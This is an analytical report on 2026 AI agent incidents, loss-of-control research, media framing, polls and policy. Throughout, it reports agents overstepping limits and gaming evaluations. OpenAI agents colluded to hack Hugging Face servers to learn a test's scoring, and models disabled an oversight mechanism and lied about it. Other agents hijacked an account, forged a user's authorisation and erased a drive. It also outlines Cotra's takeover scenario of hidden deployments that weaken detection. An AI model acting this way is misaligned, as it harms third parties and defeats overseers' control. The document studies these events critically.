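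In the gym, inbox and Hugging Face cases, and probably in Shambaugh's, the agent took a harmful step that nobody had requested, though a person had set the broader task in every case. None of these agents is known to have developed lasting goals of its own, but an agent can do just as much damage by taking a harmful shortcut to a goal that someone else set.

People regained control by ordinary means in all these cases, such as changing a setting or stopping a program. This took a long time in the Shambaugh and Hugging Face cases because people didn't know what was happening or didn't act. An agent can therefore do harm for days without resisting shutdown if nobody is watching it.

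A more capable model may recognise a planted instruction or understand that it shouldn't remove a stranger from a waiting list, but if it still makes the wrong choice, it can find more flaws and keep going for longer. The last column of the table therefore depends on whether judgement improves as fast as skill, and these cases aren't enough to show whether it does.

### Moltbook's staged posts

Moltbook's early posts about machine consciousness and the end of humanity looked to some people like the beginning of loss of control. Humans had staged or faked at least some of the posts, which might seem to discredit concern about loss of control.

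The concern about loss of control does not depend on Moltbook posts. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about machines escaping control in the early decades of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies mainly on laboratory tests. In one, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about their actions. People can criticise such tests as artificial, but fake Moltbook screenshots do not affect their results.

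Even a genuine post calling for human extinction would be weak evidence of danger, because a language model can write one without the ability, access or tendency to harm anyone. The staged posts give readers good reason to ask for logs before believing the next dramatic screenshot, and to be more careful with commentators who shared the last one.

Some people make the opposite mistake of treating Moltbook as dangerous because agents meet there. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI social platforms like Moltbook are potential accelerators of existential risk* argues that such sites could become unsupervised training grounds where agents share tools, teach one another and collude. It calls for governments to regulate them like critical infrastructure, with the power to freeze or roll back whole populations of agents.

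Moltbook's first months don't support this fear, since agents there rarely answered one another. But this is also weak evidence that agents can't coordinate, because an agent on Moltbook usually gained nothing by replying. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that organised an attack in July shared a difficult task and could immediately use what they read.

### Whether today's failures are early forms

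In September, Bengio's *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes him listing the factors as a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

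His list closely resembles the three conditions in the 2026 report, but the report requires more capability, enough to defeat attempts to regain control. The agents at Hugging Face could break into servers, but nothing suggests they could have stopped OpenAI from ending their runs, so they only partly met the first condition.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more cautious than Bengio's remark might suggest. The summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel adds that stopping the agents this time doesn't demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones, which is correct but would remain so after any number of successful shutdowns.

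*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes studies of self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about "specific component capabilities" rather than evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. An agent that can evade a monitor for an hour has one of the abilities needed for loss of control. To stay beyond control, it would have to combine that ability with several others and keep using them while people were looking for it.

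If today's failures are early forms of loss of control, the tendency behind them should persist as models improve, whereas the ordinary faults of a new product should fade as developers fix them. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's larger models resist planted instructions better, and ChatGPT's usual safeguards can make attacks on infrastructure much less likely, but OpenAI's agents probed systems more often as one training run went on.

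Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. The argument that these cases are an early form of loss of control is reasonable for the Hugging Face attack and, less clearly, for the gym booking and the article about Shambaugh, but it doesn't apply to an unprotected database.

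### Counting incidents in public posts

Counting incidents over time might show whether such behaviour is becoming more common. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) attempted such a count for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or operators want. They also included "scheming-related" incidents, in which a system disobeyed openly or concealed something without a conflicting goal.

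The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post out of 9. A score of 5 meant that the evidence was clear and an innocent explanation seemed less plausible, even if the evidence was partial or the incident minor. After removing experiments and merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

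Most of the incidents only just qualified. Claude gave 516 of them (74 per cent) a score of 5. Only one, the article about Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9.

In one incident, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the launch of a website and later claimed that the user had sent it. The harm was mostly minor or recoverable, but one coding agent that was asked to clear a cache erased the user's entire drive, including years of photographs.

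The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in complaints can't explain the whole rise. But OpenClaw came out and became popular during these months, and many more agents were running by the end, so the number of incidents per agent could have fallen while the total went up.

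It is also unclear how many of the 698 were genuine. The researchers checked Claude's scoring against that of two human experts on 52 posts. Claude's agreement with the experts' joint scores was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified. In the full set of 183,420 posts, only about one in 200 qualified. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate of 0.2 per cent, but if Claude wrongly passed that share of the full set, about 370 of the 895 qualifying reports would be mistakes.

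Mistakes in the original posts also carry over into the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe Yue's agent as "explicitly ignoring" her commands to stop, although nobody has shown that the model received them in time. They tried to filter out fake screenshots and exaggerated claims but acknowledge that some may remain.

On the other hand, the method misses every incident that nobody noticed or that people reported somewhere other than X, so the true number could be far higher than 698. The study can't establish how often agents disobey and deceive people in ordinary use, but it is good evidence that they sometimes do, including in ways that researchers had mostly seen in experiments.

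The organisation has continued the count as its Loss of Control Observatory. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94 per cent from about 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by August. But the original study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, incidents halved by June and then returned to roughly their earlier level. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in July, which may have prompted people to report more. The observatory also uses "loss of control" more broadly than the 2026 report defines it, since most incidents in the original study were small failures that people could put right.

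Lists of notable incidents are even less suitable for measuring frequency. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models. Anthropic's large share reflects its disclosure practices at least as much as its models' behavior. METR also quickly picked out the most interesting examples of cheating from its own tests.

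### Means and motive before the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined more directly whether agents could escape oversight. METR studied whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The companies gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning.

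METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take. Motive is whether they might attempt such actions, which doesn't require feelings or desires. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* explains that the agents didn't have the judgement or reliability to survive a serious investigation, and that METR wasn't claiming they could take over. METR did expect rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it also warned of collusion between agents.

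Some summaries were more definite. The interviewer Robert Wiblin said that AI models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" at all four companies, omitting METR's "plausibly". That qualification is important because METR had not reported finding such a deployment.

The companies also had some influence over what METR published. They could redact non-public information, and any of them could withdraw without METR announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR admits it omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with developers. But METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

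The events of July fit METR's conclusion fairly well. Hundreds of agents organised without permission, and their effort mostly collapsed when their runs ended. The agents colluded, as METR had warned, but this wasn't quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them itself. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to find out how a test was scored, which is a narrower motive than acquiring more computing power, the one in Wiblin's example.

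### Cotra's warning and Newport's reply to the alarm

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, published a personal assessment when their report came out in late August. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases had typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a forbidden file. In the attack, more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects, and some sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group.

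The takeover Cotra describes would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden deployment on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect it and bring in newer models as the company built them. As staff delegated more work, the agents could gain control of the company and of future AI development. If governments and armed forces depended on the same AI systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. Cotra predicted that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

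Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, had already argued in July that most people had little to fear. ExploitGym tests how well AI systems can hack, Newport pointed out, so this system was built to get around network restrictions and break into servers. A language model only produces text, and another program turns that text into actions. The model's plans are often strange, so developers have to restrict such tests carefully. Newport thought OpenAI had been reckless in trying to catch up with Anthropic.

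Newport wrote a month before Cotra, in response to alarmed news coverage, and had much less information. Some later findings support the charge of carelessness, especially the finding that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after seeing the agents' message board. Even the UN panel considers the immediate lesson to be that basic cybersecurity was neglected.

Other findings count against Newport's broader conclusion. Many agents acknowledged in writing that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The strongest evidence is Transluce's record of agents trying to hack public websites, because those agents were apparently there only to look up ordinary facts.

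OpenAI also changed its view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue but later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Several critics think that "misaligned" and "rogue" are the wrong words. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN brief makes a failure of company oversight look like a technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such language can hinder investigations of the company. They are right that OpenAI chose the training, the test and the safeguards. But a company can be responsible for agent behaviour it didn't intend, so blaming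 OpenAI doesn't require denying the misalignment.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that the agents were following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block, not "cheating" or "hacking". That is hard to reconcile with the agents running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, since an intrusion can also follow a logical path that no one blocked.

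Cotra's reading has weaknesses too. "More than halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The attack showed a large advance in cooperation and ambition, but it gave much weaker evidence that agents could stay hidden or survive a shutdown. The agents were easy to notice, and they aimed their tampering at an automated scorer. Cotra acknowledges this last point but thinks they could easily have aimed at people instead, which nobody has tested.

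Events since August have given some support to both Newport and Cotra. The intrusion in Australia shows that Hugging Face was not an isolated case, and the agent that reached the live internet on 20 September suggests that containment is harder than Newport implied. But OpenAI stopped that run, and nothing public suggests that the agent tried to disable the company's monitoring, as Cotra's scenario would require.

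OpenAI decided in October to cut off internet access during training. This does little to prevent the takeover Cotra describes, because that would start on the company's own machines. Cotra also fears that later agents will hide better, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one. If so, a year without known incidents would be less reassuring than it sounds. The best check would be for outside investigators to search the companies' internal records regularly, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

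### Many small harms

AI might cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms, without a takeover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and distinguishes it from decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, security failures and loss of trust gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

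Accumulative risk can arise even if people keep control of every AI system, so it is closer to passive than to active loss of control, as the 2026 report defines them. The report discusses a similar process, in which damage to individuals' autonomy builds up across economic, political and social systems until it crosses a threshold. It calls such outcomes "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no good way to measure them.

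Small harms add up only if they last. If agents cause 300 harmful incidents a month and each takes a week to put right, about 70 are unresolved at any time. If each takes five years, the number eventually levels off at about 18,000. Most of the harms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were easy to repair, which counts against rapid accumulation. But their method would probably miss slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust, because people are unlikely to post screenshots of it.

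Small harms must also make one another worse, or make society less able to cope. There are a few signs of this. Moltbook's leak exposed keys to accounts on other services, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through other people's accounts. Turning agents away also takes time from the volunteers who maintain widely used software. These effects are real, but they are far from enough to make an institution fail.

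Institutions also adapt. Moltbook reset its tokens, matplotlib changed its rules and OpenAI tightened its monitoring, so each incident left some defences stronger. Kasirzadeh's argument would be much more persuasive if repairs took longer each year, or if the same people faced more incidents than they could handle. Existing counts cover the number of incidents but not how long the damage lasts, so they can't show whether either is happening.

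## How framing shapes what the public understands

Most people learn about such events from headlines and posts, whose writers have already decided what kind of event took place, and hardly anyone will read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents or Wiz's report on Moltbook's database. Risk framing means choosing how to describe a risk, whom to blame and what fix to propose. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), an interview study of AI professionals, found that they used frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting events, partly to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

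### From "takeoff" to "theater" in nine days

In Moltbook's first days, the most famous descriptions of it came from amazed technologists. Karpathy thought it was close to a takeoff. Elon Musk, quoted in Collins and Boulos's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, went further and called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI becomes superintelligent and people can no longer control it. Anyone who accepted that description had little reason to blame anyone in particular or to care about a missing database rule.

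The discussion soon turned to security, after researchers revealed the open database. Roytburg reported that by 2 February Karpathy was calling the site a "dumpster fire" and advising people not to run such agents on their computers. The AI critic Gary Marcus compared OpenClaw to "a weaponized aerosol". These warnings put the blame on careless developers and on owners who handed over their passwords.

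Another description followed on 6 February, when MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's article "Moltbook was peak AI theater" (shared in Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?*). According to Business Today (2026), the article found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post Karpathy shared. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quoted its view that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy". On this account, impostors and the people who believed them were to blame.

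Some of the debunking went too far. Agents visited Moltbook on a schedule, without their owners ordering each visit, yet Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that develops agent systems for businesses, claimed in Schneier's extract that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction". The leaked API keys were real, but the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 declared that everything about Moltbook was hype. Harlan Stewart, who had traced several of the misleading screenshots, told Fortune (2026) that agents performing tasks autonomously was "not science fiction".

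Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggested asking whether the posts had real causes and effects, a more useful question than whether they were real or role play. For example, is an agent that complains about working on a cryptocurrency site actually working on one? Even a staged post can matter by this standard, because another agent may act on it.

Some people had a financial stake in the excitement. MOLT, a cryptocurrency token that appeared alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800 per cent within 24 hours, and climbed faster after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. NDTV reported a rise of more than 7,000 per cent. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting point, because a new token costs almost nothing at first. More usefully, DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports a peak market value of $93 million, followed by a fall of 75 per cent.

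A price that rises by 1,800 per cent and then falls by 75 per cent is still nearly five times its starting level, so the earliest buyers could have made a large profit while those who bought at the peak lost three-quarters of their money. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* links the change in mood about Moltbook to the disclosure of the database flaw. The disclosure may not explain the crash, since tokens based on internet fads often collapse without such news. Neither outlet could confirm that Moltbook's team had anything to do with MOLT.

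Collins and Boulos argue that the hype hid more ordinary dangers, such as criminals tricking agents into giving away credit-card details, viruses passing between agents, and bots spreading political misinformation. They are only partly right about Moltbook itself. Journalists reported the site's database flaw three days after it opened, and its fame probably helped attract the researchers who found the flaw. But the larger studies of spam and planted instructions came out after the hype had faded, when fewer people were paying attention.

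Their own description also omits that many of the agents ran on their owners' computers, which was a large part of the danger. They write that the bots were repeating patterns "in a controlled environment", which sounds like a laboratory.

### Competing accounts of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, people described the attack in several competing ways. The most dramatic description was that AI had gone rogue. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the attack "GPT's first felony", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, renewed calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

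Calling the attack a felony presents the model as the wrongdoer. There is some basis for this, since many agents had noted in writing that the attack was outside their task, but the word leaves out OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and let the test continue after an alarm.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the rogue-AI story a distraction. Khlaaf argued that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous models let the company avoid responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits similarly described "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

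OpenAI's August report later supported much of this criticism. But while negligence explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the software in their test. Khlaaf said the models had no autonomy or intent. Whether they have anything like human intent is debatable, but nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, blamed nobody in particular. It used the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", one that complex technology makes practically inevitable. Its main comparison was the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell graduate student released in November 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it spread to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and halted many of them.

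The Morris worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team began with four part-time workers, and the international network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop. The foundation wants a similar network for incidents involving AI agents and fears that banning whole categories of experiments would hold back progress without making anyone safer. The network is a more practical proposal than most of the others, because when agents were attacking Hugging Face, it had no one to ask whose they were.

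The theory itself fits the case less well. Perrow was writing about accidents that even flawless management could not prevent, whereas OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop this one. Perrow also concluded that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation acknowledges this but thinks society may decide that an accident is less of a burden than rebuilding the technology. In this case, though, Hugging Face bore much of the burden of OpenAI's decisions.

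In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of control as evidence of how powerful the models were. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products.

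Klonick did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack. Some of the admiration also came from outside OpenAI, as Hugging Face's own chief executive called it "mind-blowing" that the agents had done everything autonomously. Klonick was writing in July, and OpenAI's August report is much harder to read as advertising because it describes the warnings that staff had missed. Klonick's conclusion that the models escaped because someone left the door open is also too simple. By OpenAI's account, the models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

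The attack also met with a good deal of scoffing, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considered a distortion in its own right. The column, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answered three arguments from social media:

- To the claim that the attack was a marketing stunt, it replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that the police were involved.
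- To the claim that software has no intentions, it replied that a company with hackers in its servers has more urgent concerns.
- To the claim that the models were only imitating science fiction from their training data, it replied that this should make people more worried, not less.

Platformer said that AI companies are responsible for what their models do and that they do not fully control them, which fits the later evidence. But the column mostly argued with anonymous commenters, and it gave only two sentences to the stronger argument that OpenAI could benefit from how it described a real failure. The word "denialism" is also a frame, because it groups people who doubt a company's account with people who deny climate change.

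### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Khlaaf's complaint about distraction predates the attack. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this appeal. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophic risks from AI reduces concern about its present harms.

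*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the favourable results afterwards.

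The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

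Even people who had just read about existential risks thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones. The table shows how reading headlines about existential risks changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. In the last column, a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

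| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
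| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the uncorrected p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall of 0.42 points, at least with that experiment's questions.

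The results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. But the experiments measured opinions straight after one short reading, not after months of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, so they didn't have to choose between risks. And the headlines came from early 2024, before there had been a real attack like the one on Hugging Face.

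### Whether wording matters

Words such as "rogue" make software sound like a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even an ordinary verb can have this effect. "ChatGPT says" invites readers to imagine a speaker who means something.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether anthropomorphic language changes opinions. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the readers got a version with human-like wording, such as a statement that nobody understands how models "think", and half got a version without it. They asked the readers about AI before and after the reading and analysed 815 responses.

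The combined data favoured the conclusion that the wording had no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including how much people blamed developers and whether they feared losing control of AI. The result for the thirteenth was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned explicitly of AI catastrophe. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but their fear of losing control of AI did not clearly change, and they did not blame developers any less. This group had no matching control group, so the evidence is weaker than that from the comparison of wordings, but it suggests that a text's argument matters more than its choice of verbs.

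This is some evidence against Khlaaf's worry that talk of autonomous machines shields companies from blame. It isn't decisive, because the neutral texts didn't describe an attack that readers could blame on anyone. A better test would use two versions of the same report on the Hugging Face attack, one with "rogue agents" as the subject and one with "OpenAI", and ask readers who should pay for the damage.

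### Arguments, incidents and new audiences

People who know little about AI risk seem easiest to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates.

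The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group. After an hour of discussion, people may also give the answer they think the speaker wants. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some support for the pattern among experts. It randomly assigned AI experts to read different passages and found only small, inconclusive changes in their views.

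Campaigners also need to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children's welfare mobilised people most and those about existential risk least. The study came eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real event to talk about.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on tests in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies to make catastrophic risks believable. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the attack, and both groups found the risks much more plausible. Most participants had never heard of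 Hugging Face, and many were horrified.

The story may have worked because it was true and concrete, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument about AI making people stupid with one about AI being dehumanising. Engagious published no measured effect and didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. It also framed the story as a model escaping, hacking and deceiving, and never tested a version in which OpenAI was careless, which might have persuaded people just as well.

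### Public opinion since July 2026

Polls can measure what people believed after a summer of stories about rogue agents, but not how much the stories contributed to those beliefs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents.

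Most of the public had not accepted the rogue-AI account. About 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Answers to that question showed no large effect from the attack, although people may see hacked servers as having little to do with daily life. The release doesn't give an earlier figure for fears about human survival.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that the two kinds of concern can coexist, but this poll, too, let people rate everything as important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow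 AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about science but worried about jobs.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. The surveys were nearly two years apart, so these figures alone don't show that the Hugging Face attack caused much of the rise.

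Pollsters and journalists also frame the issue. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found in June that between 59 and 78 per cent of likely voters supported oversight of AI, depending on the question. Some of that gap reflects differences in the proposals as well as the wording. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. People can think that something could happen without being terrified of it, and in the Quinnipiac poll only 38 per cent were "very concerned".

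### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

The distraction hypothesis is also a claim about institutions, which the experiments didn't test. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about losing a job, but newspapers have a limited number of reporters, foundations have limited budgets and legislatures have limited time. A new subject can therefore displace an old one even if everyone cares about both.

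*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating Hoes and Gilardi's study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Freire and colleagues more carefully take the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether such narratives affect funding, public agendas and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies gaps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. In one version of the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't show that anyone paid less attention to present harms, since a larger industry also attracts more critics.

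Talk of the singularity did not stop reporters from covering Moltbook's database flaw within days, and some outlets covered both. This is only a small piece of evidence about newsrooms, and a leaked database is easy to report because a researcher can demonstrate it. A biased hiring system may take months to investigate, and an editor who needs staff for a story about rogue agents could more easily postpone that investigation.

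Researchers could test this by counting stories on present harms before and after a major event such as the Hugging Face attack, but the result could depend on whether they measured the number of stories or their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in the month before the attack, 60 of them about present harms, and 200 in the month after, 90 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, which looks like distraction, but the number has risen by half. Foundations and legislatures can't double their money and time in a month, so the share would be a more useful measure for them.

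## How framing shapes policy

Governments' responses to AI agents in 2026 followed the competing descriptions of the risk fairly closely. Chinese authorities saw a security problem and restricted where people could install OpenClaw. California blamed OpenAI for carelessness and sued it. Members of Congress who feared losing control of AI proposed requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. One way to judge each measure is whether it would have prevented any of the year's incidents, revealed them sooner or compensated the people they harmed.

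### Restrictions and advice on security

In March, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in state agencies and banks, while some local governments offered subsidies to promote it. The two policies are consistent if the danger depends on what an agent can access. On that view, a bank should keep OpenClaw away from its customers' accounts, but a small company with little to steal can try it.

The restrictions would have protected the offices they covered from exposed control panels and malicious skills, as long as staff obeyed, but they did not protect people who installed OpenClaw at home. The subsidies may have increased the number of inexperienced owners, who are the least likely to notice an exposed panel.

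Elsewhere, national cyber agencies have mostly given advice. The Australian agency recommends that a person approve an agent's actions. If Andrew Bird had followed that recommendation, the stranger would probably have kept their place on the gym's waiting list. But following the advice isn't always enough. Summer Yue had told her agent to wait for her approval, but her software didn't enforce the instruction.

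Technical standards could help more, because they apply to the people who write the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on standards for agents. A standard could, for example, require a stop command to halt the program without going through the model. But NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Most security advice is for organisations that choose to use agents, but Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had not chosen to use.

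### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) calls the agent "rogue" in its headline but summarises the claim as a lack of safeguards.

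California's suit against OpenAI rests partly on public nuisance, which under state law means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The Hugging Face hack had one main victim, so Attorney General Rob Bonta needs a broader argument. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the claim that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

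Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without predicting future disasters.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The complaint uses "lost control" much more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does.

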